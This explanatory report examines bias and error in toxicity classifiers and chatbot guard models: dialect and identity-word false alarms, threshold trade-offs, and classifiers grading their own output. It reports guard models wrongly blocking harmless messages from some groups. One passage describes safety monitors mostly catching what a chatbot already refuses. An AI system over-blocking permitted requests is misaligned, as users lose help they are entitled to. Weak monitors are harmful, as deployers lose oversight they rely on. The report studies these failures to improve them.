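Case D is harder: "Some people say immigrants are lazy. That is a stereotype, and it's wrong." The first sentence insults a group, and the second rejects the insult. A classifier has to connect "that" with the earlier claim and give the rejection enough weight. If nearly everyone who called immigrants lazy in the training data meant it, the classifier was trained on few examples of people rejecting the claim. Hartmann and colleagues list counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful remarks, among the texts that Perspective wrongly labels as hateful. This error is a particular problem for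 chatbots, because a good answer to a prejudiced question often has to repeat the prejudice in order to reject it.

A third difficulty is reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use. Hartmann and colleagues cite the HateCheck tests as evidence that Perspective flags reclaimed slurs too often. More training examples may not solve this, because a friendly message and a hostile one can have the same text and differ only in who is speaking.

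### Dialect and the people who label it

A classifier can also disadvantage a group that the text never mentions. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use, though not always. They used Perspective to score pairs of phrases with similar meanings for toxicity. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, although speakers of the dialect don't consider the second phrase toxic.

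The main study used two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that paid workers had labelled and many research teams used to train classifiers. A statistical tool estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, based on its vocabulary. In both collections, the more likely a tweet was to be in the dialect, the more likely workers were to have labelled it offensive or abusive (correlations of 0.42 and 0.36).

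Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly labeled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the study's term for usage more typical of white Americans. The second wrongly labeled tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% for African American English and 4.5% for white-aligned English.

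Checking only overall accuracy would have missed this. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, presumably because the workers had labelled so many of those tweets offensive that calling them offensive usually matched their labels. The false alarm rates may also be too low, because they were calculated as if the workers' labels were correct, and some of the tweets that workers called offensive were probably harmless.

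The gap also appeared in a separate collection of 56 million tweets, where the two classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive or abusive more than twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. Among tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, those by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive. Sap and colleagues had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than another, but the paired phrases suggest that much of the gap comes from wording alone.

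An experiment tested how much labellers contributed to the bias against African American English. Workers rated 1,351 tweets with no extra information, with a note on the tweet's dialect, or with a prompt to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers given without extra information said that the tweet could offend someone. That fell to 33.1% with the dialect note and 30.1% with the race prompt. The workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced, and three quarters of them were white, so the size of the effect might differ elsewhere. Still, the tweets were the same in each condition, so part of the problem was how people read them.

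The labellers' beliefs also affect their ratings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2022 study, also led by Maarten Sap, in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their ratings would learn both errors, blocking more harmless speech by Black users and letting through more abuse against them.

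### Do current guard models still do this?

Most of these numbers describe classifiers from before 2020, and guard models are much larger and were trained on far more text. Recent evidence suggests the problem has shrunk but hasn't gone away.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited three guard models (Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge, and Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba) and four filters that developers use to clean training data. They tested them on sentences that mentioned a gender or a place of origin, taken from ordinary web pages. The table gives the share of sentences each guard model flagged.

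| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

These rates are far higher than a deployer would see in practice, because they cover only sentences that at least one of the training-data filters had already flagged. The groups are also hard to compare, because one of those filters, a simple list of sexual words, flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central America, 61.4% of those about women and 47.3% of those about men. Many of the Central American sentences may well have come from pornographic or escort sites, in which case the guard models probably flagged them for their sexual content rather than for mentioning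 the region.

To check whether the flags were justified, Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide which to remove from training data. The students would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One example of overreach was a review that praised a character as a drag queen modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. However, the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and choosing training data is different from deciding what a bank's chatbot should say.

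More encouragingly, the audit found that Dolma, a training-data filter that learned from Jigsaw's data, flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people (20.5% against 23.0%).

Hu tested four guard models, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, on a different mix of texts, half harmful and half harmless. All four flagged fewer harmless texts than the general-purpose models, which flagged 32.9% of them on average. Some of the guard models did so partly because they flagged less of everything. ShieldGemma, for example, missed half the harmful texts. Two of the general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. This error closely resembles the one with "I am a gay man" nine years earlier, though both models are small and a third, Gemma 2, did not flag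 the sentence.

Hu doesn't break the error rates down by group or dialect, and Stranisci and colleagues compare different sentences about different groups. A cleaner test would give current guard models the same harmless sentence, changing only the group it mentions.

Recent evidence on dialect bias comes mostly from systems similar to chatbot guardrails. *How AI Fails* (2025) finds that one toxicity model wrongly flags African American English more often than standard American English at all but the most extreme thresholds, so a deployer can't remove the gap by moving the threshold. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image generators, reports that a text filter called PromptGuard blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23.4 percentage points more than in standard English. Another safety method in the same audit showed no such gap, so the bias isn't inevitable.

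### When false alarms become unequal service

If a filter's false alarms fall mainly on one group, the filter treats people unequally, even though the chatbot hasn't insulted anyone. A bank customer who mentions his husband and is refused an answer gets worse service than one who mentions his wife and is helped.

Small differences in error rates also add up over a conversation. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of one group's harmless messages and 10% of another's, and that each error is independent. Over ten harmless messages, 18% of customers in the first group would have at least one blocked, compared with 65% in the second.

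Which users are affected by false flags depends on whether the classifier checks user input or chatbot output. Dialect triggers false flags mainly at the input check, because users may write in dialect but chatbots usually answer in standard English. Identity words can trigger them at both checks. If the output check flags "gay" or "Muslim", the chatbot can't properly answer questions about same-sex adoption or Ramadan, whoever asks them.

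When developers use a classifier to clean training data, the same errors do damage that is harder to notice, because the model is never trained on the deleted text. According to Stranisci and colleagues, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, a 2021 study by Albert Xu and colleagues, showed that filtering out identity markers can make a language model work less well for the community concerned. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training collections, and that filters remove a disproportionate share of it.

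In that case the user gets a reply that misunderstands her instead of a refusal, and no guardrail will catch it because the reply is polite. In Tech Brew, Vasserman similarly warned that developers who remove too much toxic text may also remove discussion of the groups that attract abuse, and end up with a model that can't talk about those groups.

### Attempted remedies

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the identity-word problem by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles. The passages contained words such as "gay", and there were enough of them to bring the toxic share for each word into line with the rest of the data. They also matched the passages by length, because short comments were more often toxic. Then they tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences made by putting different identity words into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything".

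The main measure was AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on the artificial sentences and was almost unchanged on ordinary comments (0.960 to 0.959). Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages didn't help, so the choice of examples mattered. Vasserman said that Jigsaw used this approach in Perspective.

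The remedy is easy to apply, but it relies on a list of 51 identity words that Dixon and colleagues chose by hand, and a group whose name isn't on the list may get no benefit. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) still found toxicity classifiers that labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. They propose three remedies, including "blindness", which hides the identity word from the classifier. The two sentences should then get the same label, but the classifier also loses information that sometimes matters, such as whether a remark about slavery is aimed at Black people.

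No word list can cover a dialect, so changing the labelling is a more promising way to reduce dialect bias. Sap and colleagues found that workers labelled fewer tweets offensive when told the tweets' dialect, but the researchers did not train a new classifier on the revised labels. Another option is to choose different workers. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) compared models trained on labels from several groups of raters and found that raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity.

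More diverse raters wouldn't necessarily make a filter more lenient. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ participants, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. People who often face abuse may reasonably want stricter filtering of attacks and looser filtering of their own conversations. Changing the filter's threshold can't provide both, but better labels might.

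Hartmann and colleagues would go further and have the score show how much people agree about a text, instead of averaging out their disagreement. They also want developers to document which groups disagree. A deployer could then send a disputed reply to a person for review or use a gentler response than a refusal, but would still have to decide whose view prevails when there is no time for review.

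A deployer can test its own filter for this problem. It can take a few hundred harmless messages like those its customers send, swap the group words or rewrite the messages in another dialect, and count how many are blocked at the threshold it uses. Artificial sentences can miss problems that appear in real ones, which is presumably why Jigsaw later built a large test set of real comments, labeled with the identities they mention. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) describes this test set.

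## From score to blocked reply: thresholds, errors and what filtering achieves

A classifier that makes these mistakes can still be worth using, mainly for practical reasons.

### The practical case for a filter

Filters are fast. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, a 2025 comparison, timed two dedicated filters at about 0.04 and 0.05 seconds per check, a delay users wouldn't notice. General-purpose language models that reasoned about each text before judging it took up to 8.6 seconds. Filters can also run on cheap hardware. Many of IBM's detectors need no graphics chip, and Achintalwar and colleagues found a design that kept 95% of a standard classifier's accuracy and ran seven times faster on an ordinary processor.

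An output filter needs only the text of a reply, so it works with any model. A bank that switches to another supplier's chatbot can keep its filter and settings. It can also change the filter without retraining the chatbot, for instance if a new insult starts to spread. Google's guidance for developers describes a custom classifier that reached an F1 of 0.80 on a hate-speech data set after training on only 200 examples. Developers can also adjust some ready-made guard models. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they can switch Llama Guard 3 on for some categories of harm and leave it off for others.

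The deployer can also log each score with the reply and the action taken. Staff can then look up why a customer got a refusal, and test a new threshold on last month's replies before adopting it. In the guardrail test described earlier, Cognetti and Krishnamachari saved the model's replies and the filter's scores, then calculated what would have happened at other thresholds without running the model again. The drawback is that a log of blocked replies also contains sensitive conversations.

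Perhaps the strongest argument for filtering is that it gives a well-trained model a second line of defence. If a model writes a slur once in 10,000 replies and the filter catches 95% of slurs, users see one in 200,000 replies. But this assumes that the filter catches the model's rare failures as reliably as it catches slurs in general, which may be too generous. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four guard models on harmful requests, including 130 involving hate or harassment. The chatbot answered half of those 130. Together, the guard models caught the requests it refused 1.78 times as often as the ones it answered, which are the ones a deployer most needs them to catch.

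### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful replies but also more harmless ones, so the best setting depends on how bad the deployer thinks each error is. Suppose a reply has probability *p* of being harmful, and let *M* be how bad it is to miss a harmful reply and *F* how bad it is to block a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). A deployer that considers missing a harmful reply 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one should therefore block any reply with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being harmful.

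The formula works only if the classifier's scores are reliable probabilities, and often they aren't. A deployer therefore has to run the filter on labelled texts and count the errors at several thresholds.

In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's results, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 cut the share of harmless prompts blocked from 10.8% to 4.0%, but increased the share of harmful prompts answered from 2.4% to 4.6%. The effect depended heavily on the type of prompt. Harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of blunt requests, scored 0.98 on average, so most thresholds caught nearly all of them. Harmful prompts from XSTest were harder to classify, and the same change increased the share answered from 7.5% to 14.5%. A company that tested its filter only on blunt requests could easily conclude that the threshold hardly mattered.

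A threshold can also perform worse in use than in testing. When the researchers chose a threshold that blocked at most 10% of harmless prompts in one part of their data, it blocked 14% of harmless prompts in the rest.

Some classifiers leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When the model was limited to false alarms on 1% of harmless content, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

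A deployer can also treat uncertain cases separately. Users of an internal IBM system complained that the implicit-hate detector flagged too much innocuous text. Achintalwar and colleagues let it abstain when both labels seemed plausible, and its F1 on the remaining texts improved by 4%. A person or another program still has to judge the texts it skips.

### A worked example with a million replies

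This example uses invented numbers. A chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 are open abuse, 2,000 imply a stereotype and the other 997,900 are harmless. At its middle threshold, the filter catches 95% of the open abuse and 35% of the implied stereotypes, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. The other two thresholds show what might happen if the deployer made the filter more lenient or stricter.

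| | No filter | High threshold (lenient) | Middle threshold | Low threshold (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open abuse blocked, of 100 | 0 | 80 | 95 | 99 |
| Implied stereotypes blocked, of 2,000 | 0 | 200 | 700 | 1,100 |
| Harmless replies blocked, of 997,900 | 0 | 998 | 9,979 | 49,895 |
| All replies blocked | 0 | 1,278 | 10,774 | 51,094 |
| Harmful share of blocked replies | – | 21.9% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
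| Open abuse that reaches users | 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| All harmful replies that reach users | 2,100 | 1,820 | 1,305 | 901 |

At the middle threshold, the filter blocks 10,774 replies, of which only 795 (7.4%) are harmful. It cuts openly abusive replies from 100 to 5, but harmful replies overall fall only from 2,100 to 1,305, because implied stereotypes are far more common than open abuse in this example and the filter misses most of them. The company could truthfully say that its filter stops 95% of abusive replies, even though 62% of all harmful replies still get through.

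Each step towards a stricter filter blocks more harmless replies per harmful reply caught than the last. Going from no filter to the high threshold blocks between three and four harmless replies for every harmful one. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one blocks about 17 more harmless replies for each extra harmful one, and moving from the middle to the low one blocks about 99. A deployer that considers letting a harmful reply through 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one should therefore choose the middle threshold, but one that considers it only 10 times as bad should choose the high one.

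This calculation treats a slur and an implied stereotype as equally bad. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops four more slurs and 400 more implied stereotypes, but it also blocks almost 40,000 more harmless replies. A company worried only about slurs would probably keep the middle threshold.

The choice of threshold also depends on what the system does after blocking a reply. If it has the model generate another reply and that one passes, a false alarm causes only a short delay for the user. The deployer can then set a lower threshold than if every block produced a refusal.

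### False alarms in real use

A false alarm rate of 1% is plausible, but some current filters do worse. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of a new guard model blocked 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless text replies from real use, and 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless user messages. In the example above, the reply rates would produce about 23,000 or more false alarms instead of 9,979.

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen user prompts to Polish language models. Two annotators read every flagged prompt, and a third settled disagreements. They judged each classifier by its own list of forbidden content. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

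| Classifier | Prompts flagged, of 3,000 | Harmful | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.1 | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.0 | 110 | 74 | 36 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 |

The smaller Llama Guard was wrong about 92% of the prompts it flagged, even by its own rules. Its precision was about as low as in the invented example, although harmful text was much more common here. The prompts were in Polish, though, and Llama Guard may well do better in English. The researchers were also testing their own product against its rivals. Since nobody read the prompts that no classifier had flagged, we can't tell from the test how many harmful ones each classifier missed.

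Version 1.0 of Bielik Guard was too quick to flag messages about crime, so Wróbel and colleagues corrected the threshold for that category in the next version. On real messages, false alarms fell from 36 to 19, but correct flags also fell, from 74 to 66. On a separate set of prompts, nearly all of them about crime, recall dropped from 70% to 56%. The researchers accepted this because too many false alarms might lead people to switch the filter off.

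Test sets with a lot of harmful text can hide this problem. *Baszta* (2026), which describes another Polish classifier, uses one in which 43.7% of the texts are harmful. Precision looks much better on such a set than on real messages, so the resulting ranking is a poor guide to which filter a bank should buy.

These figures mostly concern user messages. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also measured the effect of filtering replies in their tiered system. The filter checked 79 replies, without the questions that prompted them, and blocked 13. One of the researchers read those 13 and found that six were safe. The filter reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 but raised the number of harmless prompts refused from 4 to 10. One of the blocked replies answered a question about choking an opponent in judo.

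### What human judges found in 2020

The best early evidence that filters work is *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, a Facebook study by Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020). They added several classifiers to BlenderBot, a chatbot trained largely on Reddit conversations. If a classifier flagged the user's message or the bot's reply, the bot changed the subject with a line such as "How about we talk about Gary Numan?"

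To test the system, the researchers paid people to chat with various bots and provoke them into saying something offensive. They kept 180 of these conversations, had each system write the next reply, and asked three people to judge whether it was acceptable. They also counted how often each system changed the subject in ordinary, friendly chat.

| System | Replies judged acceptable after provocation | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
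|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | – |
| With an older classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| With a new safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| With a classifier also trained on provocations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| With that classifier and a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |
| Trained to change the subject, with no filter | 75.6% | 0.0% |

The classifier trained on provocations cut unacceptable replies from 45% to under 6% and almost never interrupted a normal conversation. In a separate comparison, people showed no significant preference for talking to the unfiltered bot. Filtering also worked better than training the model to change the subject by itself.

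These results probably overstate somewhat how well the filter works. Its training conversations came from the same exercise as the test conversations, so the provocations in both were very similar. With only 180 replies, the difference between 94.4% and 96.6% is about four replies. All the judges were English speakers in the United States. BlenderBot, like the other unfiltered chatbots in the test, was also easy to provoke, and a filter has less to remove from a model that already refuses most provocations.

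The test covered offensive replies of all kinds, so its results are weak evidence about bias in particular. Xu and colleagues also made a version of BlenderBot that used roughly half as many gendered words. The judges found 55.6% of its replies acceptable, about the same as before. They noted that this was arguably the wrong test for such a change, which seems right, because a judge who reads one reply can't tell whether a bot talks about men more often than women.

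They also tried to stop the model from using any word on a list of offensive terms. Without a list, a classifier flagged 10.0% of the model's replies to Reddit conversations. The two general word lists lowered this only to 9.1% and 7.9%, because the model could still write offensive replies using permitted words.

### Cleaner scores, and what they cost

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) examined the side effects more closely. The researchers, at DeepMind, tried three ways to make a language model less toxic: removing toxic documents from its training data, steering its word choice as it wrote, and filtering its output. The output filter had the model write up to four continuations of a text and stopped at the first with a very low toxicity score. If none qualified, the filter chose the one with the lowest score.

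The model continued each sentence opening from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times, and Perspective scored the results. For harmless openings, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 44% with no intervention and 5% with the output filter. The largest cut to the training data reduced it to 17%, and combining that cut with the output filter reduced it to 1%.

The researchers then asked people to rate 300 continuations from each version of the model. The human ratings also improved, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after the strongest interventions, people considered most of the continuations with very high Perspective scores harmless, because the filters had already removed most of the real abuse. In the version with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective flagged contained the word "gay", up from 4.1% in the original model. Further reductions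 in the score might come mainly from removing harmless mentions of gay people.

Perspective's scores also differed from human ratings on dialect. When the researchers used tweets in African American English as openings, Perspective scored the original model's continuations as more toxic than those for white-aligned English. Human raters scored the two almost the same (averages of 0.11 and 0.10), although they read only 100 continuations for each dialect.

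Filtering the training data had the clearest drawbacks. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as a model a third of its size. Predictions got worse for every group the researchers checked, but they worsened more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for African American English than for white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also found that every technique it tested made models worse at predicting harmless tweets, though training the techniques on website comments probably caused some of that loss.

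By the same measure, the output filter seemed to have almost no side effects, but Welbl and colleagues showed mathematically why this is weak evidence. The measure is loss, which is higher when a model gives real text a lower probability. If a filter's chance of accepting any given text is at least *ε*, the text's probability after filtering is at least *ε* times what it was before. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), loss per token therefore rises by at most −ln(*ε*) ÷ *n*.

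Suppose a badly biased filter rejects 99 of every 100 texts that mention actresses, so *ε* is 0.01. For a 100-token text, the loss per token rises by at most 0.046, compared with the original model's loss of about 3.4 on such text. The loss would barely change even though the filter had almost stopped the system from writing about actresses. Counting blocked harmless replies by group is a much better test.

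### A replication in 2026

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated an earlier experiment with DExperts, a method that steers a model as it writes. It is not a guardrail, because it changes the reply during writing instead of checking the finished text. It combines the main model with two smaller helpers, one trained on non-toxic comments and the other on toxic ones. For each possible next word, the system calculates

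main model's probability × (non-toxic helper's probability ÷ toxic helper's probability)^*α*

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The researchers set *α*, the strength of the steering, to 1.5. If the toxic helper considers a word four times as likely as the non-toxic helper does, its probability falls to an eighth of what it was before rescaling.

The main model was the smallest GPT-2, which is old and limited. Without steering, 95.8% of its continuations of RealToxicityPrompts openings counted as safe, meaning that Perspective scored them below 0.5. Steering made the remaining 4.2% safe too, but raised the average time to write a continuation from 0.2 to 2 seconds.

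The 4.2% failure rate is not directly comparable with the 44% in the DeepMind study. Surana and colleagues generated one continuation per opening, while Welbl and colleagues generated 25 and counted the opening as a failure if any was toxic. If each continuation independently had a 4.2% chance of being toxic, 66% of openings would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

The steered model did slightly worse, with 98.5% of continuations safe, when the openings came from ToxiGen, a collection of statements that express prejudice against minorities without slurs. Surana and colleagues conclude that steering works less well against implicit hate, which is plausible because the toxic helper had learned mostly from openly abusive comments. However, they didn't run the unsteered model on ToxiGen, so the experiment doesn't show how much steering helped. The continuations were also longer,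 at up to 30 tokens instead of 20, which gave the model more chances to produce unsafe text.

The bigger problem is that Perspective was the only tool used to score the continuations. If it missed some that repeated a stereotype in polite language, the real figure is lower than 98.5%.

### When classifiers grade their own work

Suppose the company in the invented example tests its filter with the classifier and threshold that the filter itself uses. Before filtering, the classifier labels 10,774 of the million replies harmful. After filtering, it labels none harmful, because the filter has removed every reply it flags. The company reports a 100% reduction, although 1,305 harmful replies still reach users and the 9,979 harmless replies it blocked are counted as successes.

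Much of the research uses the same detectors for filtering and evaluation. When Welbl and colleagues filtered training data, they used Perspective both to choose the documents and to score the resulting model. Achintalwar and colleagues describe using IBM's detectors to clean training data, check output and evaluate models. Reusing detectors saves a lot of work, but any kind of harm they miss can go unnoticed at every stage.

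Filtering with one classifier and grading with another helps less than it might seem, because classifiers trained on similar labels are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Welbl and colleagues deliberately filtered output with a classifier separate from the grader, but it was trained on Civil Comments, a collection that Jigsaw's researchers had labelled for toxicity. In the 2026 replication, the two helpers were also trained on Jigsaw's comments, and Jigsaw's Perspective then graded the output. In 2020, Xu and colleagues wrote that a filter graded by the same classifier "will appear to be perfect", and that with a different classifier the result depends largely on how similar the two are. They therefore relied on human judges for their filtered systems.

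The increase from 55% to more than 94% acceptable replies in their study is sound evidence that a filter can stop offensive replies, because people did the rating. The improvement in human ratings at DeepMind is also sound evidence, as is the finding there that most of the remaining high scores were false alarms. The false alarm counts from the Polish prompts are reliable too, since annotators read every flagged prompt. The reduction from 44% to 5% at DeepMind and the 100% and 98.5% in the replication are much weaker evidence, because they mainly show that Perspective flagged less text.

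Human ratings have limits too. The DeepMind raters worked from a slightly adapted version of Jigsaw's own instructions, so their ratings measured much the same thing as Perspective's scores. The raters also disagreed with one another fairly often.

Human ratings are also expensive, especially for measuring misses. A deployer can check false alarms by reading only the replies its filter blocked, but to find misses it has to read replies that passed, almost all of which are harmless. In the invented example, 1,000 randomly chosen replies that passed the filter would contain one or two harmful ones on average, so finding 100 harmful replies would mean reading about 76,000.

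## How a reply can stereotype a group without offending

Human judges can also miss biased replies if they are looking only for offensive ones. The raters in the studies above decided whether a text was acceptable or toxic, and many of them would probably have rated case B, the reply that calls women "naturally suited to care work", acceptable. A text can offend readers, convey or reinforce a demeaning or limiting belief about a group, do both, or do neither.

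| | Conveys such a belief | Doesn't convey one |
|---|---|---|
| **Most readers would be offended** | "Immigrants are lazy scum." | "You're a moron and nobody here likes you." |
| **Few readers would be offended** | Case B, on women and care work | Case C, the gay man who has moved to Leeds |

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea from philosophy to separate stereotyping from offence. Speech act theory distinguishes the words of a sentence, the act somebody performs with them, and the effects on the world. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question about ability, works as a request, and ends with somebody passing the salt. The paper treats stereotyping as an act, and consequences such as changed beliefs or hurt feelings as effects. A text can therefore contain a stereotype even if it offends nobody. The paper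 also counts positive and neutral stereotypes, including the "model minority" image of Asian Americans.

### How the belief gets across

The plainest way to convey a stereotype is a generic sentence, one about a whole category, such as "women are emotional". It doesn't specify how many women are emotional, so a person who meets a calm woman can treat her as an exception and keep the belief. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie propose in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* that children take generic sentences as a sign that a category is natural and objective. On their account, even "Girls are great at math" can lead a child to think of girls and boys as fundamentally different kinds of people.

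That may go too far. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, described an invented social group to 240 American children in generic sentences. The children always concluded that the group's traits were more than a coincidence. Four- and five-year-olds attributed the traits to upbringing, while older children chose between upbringing and biology depending on the trait. A generic sentence therefore seems to suggest a real pattern without specifying its cause, which the word "naturally" supplies in case B.

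A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without asserting it. The sentence "Here is how your female staff can overcome their fear of negotiating" takes the fear for granted and draws attention to the advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how hearers often adjust their picture of the world to fit such an assumption, a process called accommodation.

The user can supply the assumption too. Suppose a manager writes, "Women get too emotional in negotiations, so how should I prepare my team?" and the chatbot answers, "Short role-plays can help people stay calm under pressure." The reply is sensible and mentions no group, but it accepts the manager's premise by leaving it unchallenged. A filter that checks replies without the questions, as in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's tiered system, cannot detect this.

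Implicature is conveying one thing by saying another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites damning with faint praise as a familiar example. If a chatbot drafts a reference for a Black engineer that calls him punctual and well-spoken but never mentions his engineering, an employer may infer that there was little in it to praise.

Even a statement of equality can imply that one group is better. Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, argue that this wording makes boys the standard against which girls are measured, which hints that boys have more talent. Doherty, Flusberg and Holmes (2020), in *"Girls Are as Good as Boys" Implies Boys Are Better*, repeated one of Chestnut and Markman's experiments with 338 Americans. Among participants who read nothing beforehand, 67% said that boys were more naturally skilled at maths, compared with 58% of those who had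 read that girls do as well as boys (not significantly lower) and 37% of those who had read that boys do as well as girls.

The usual wording did little to correct people's bias, though it didn't make them more biased. Word order affected only the 24% of participants who didn't name the equality statements as an influence on their answer. In that group, 92% chose boys after the usual wording and 48% after the reverse. Chestnut and Markman had also asked people directly whether the usual wording was biased against girls, and those people rated it relatively unbiased.

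Selective statistics stereotype partly by implication, because readers assume that a writer has picked the figures that matter. Suppose an employer asks what to consider before hiring a 30-year-old woman, and the chatbot gives only the average length of maternity leave. The figure may be correct, but giving it alone presents her mainly as someone who will take leave.

Compliments can also limit people. Psychologists use the term benevolent sexism for attitudes that seem protective or admiring but keep women in traditional roles. *Coping with Job Resources for Female Employees' Thriving at Work* gives the example of a woman who stops seeking promotion after someone kindly tells her that "being a manager would be too stressful for you".

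*The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes* (Kay, Day and colleagues, 2013) tested how readers react to a flattering stereotype. In the first experiment, 52 students read one of two fake newspaper articles, which claimed that scientists had found Black people to be either superior athletes or less intelligent. Of those who read about athletic ability, 44% said the article was biased, compared with 74% of those who read about intelligence. In a second experiment, the intelligence article raised negative emotions, while readers of the athletics article felt about the same as readers of an article on the seabed.

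In a third experiment, participants rated how far nature explains differences between Black and white people, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 6.0 after the flattering article, 4.9 after the insulting one and 5.1 after the one on the seabed. The compliment aroused less suspicion and affected beliefs more than the insult did. The samples were small, though the researchers got the same pattern when they repeated the third experiment. They recruited no Black participants, so these results show how a compliment affects bystanders, not the people it describes.

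### Writing down what a text implies

An annotator who can only mark a text "offensive" or "not offensive" has nowhere to record any of this. Social Bias Frames, the scheme that Sap and colleagues designed, adds separate fields for what the text implies and about whom. Case B might be filled in like this:

| Field | Possible answers | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | Yes, maybe, no | No, or maybe |
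| Did the author mean to offend? | Yes, probably, probably not, no | No |
| Is it lewd? | Yes, maybe, no | No |
| Does it target or refer to a group? | Yes, no | Yes |
| Which group? | Free text | Women |
| What does it imply about the group? | Free text | "Women are made for caring jobs", "women are less suited to other work" |
| Does the author seem to belong to the group? | Yes, maybe, no | No |

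The scheme was built for posts by people, so its questions about intent and group membership make little sense for a chatbot. The two free-text fields are the valuable part, because the annotator has to put the belief into words. But annotators skipped these fields for any post they considered inoffensive, so a "no" to the first question would put case B into the data with no stereotype attached. The wording "offensive to anyone" makes a "yes" more likely than a question about the annotator's own feelings would, since somebody might well object to case B.

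The data set contains 44,671 posts, each labeled by three annotators, and about 34,000 pairs of a group and an implied statement. Most of the posts came from Twitter, collections of offensive jokes, and websites and forums known for hate. Only 2,011, or 4.5%, came from a collection of possible microaggressions, which are small and often unintended slights. These posts are probably the closest to what a polite chatbot would write.

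Sap and colleagues trained models to fill in the frame. The best reached an F1 of 78.8% for offensiveness. The researchers scored free-text answers with BLEU, which measures how many words and word pairs a generated answer shares with the annotators' answers. The same model scored 77.0 out of 100 when naming the group and 52.2 when stating what the post implied. F1 counts correct labels and BLEU counts shared words, so the fairer comparison is between the two BLEU scores, although there are more ways to phrase an implication than to name a group.

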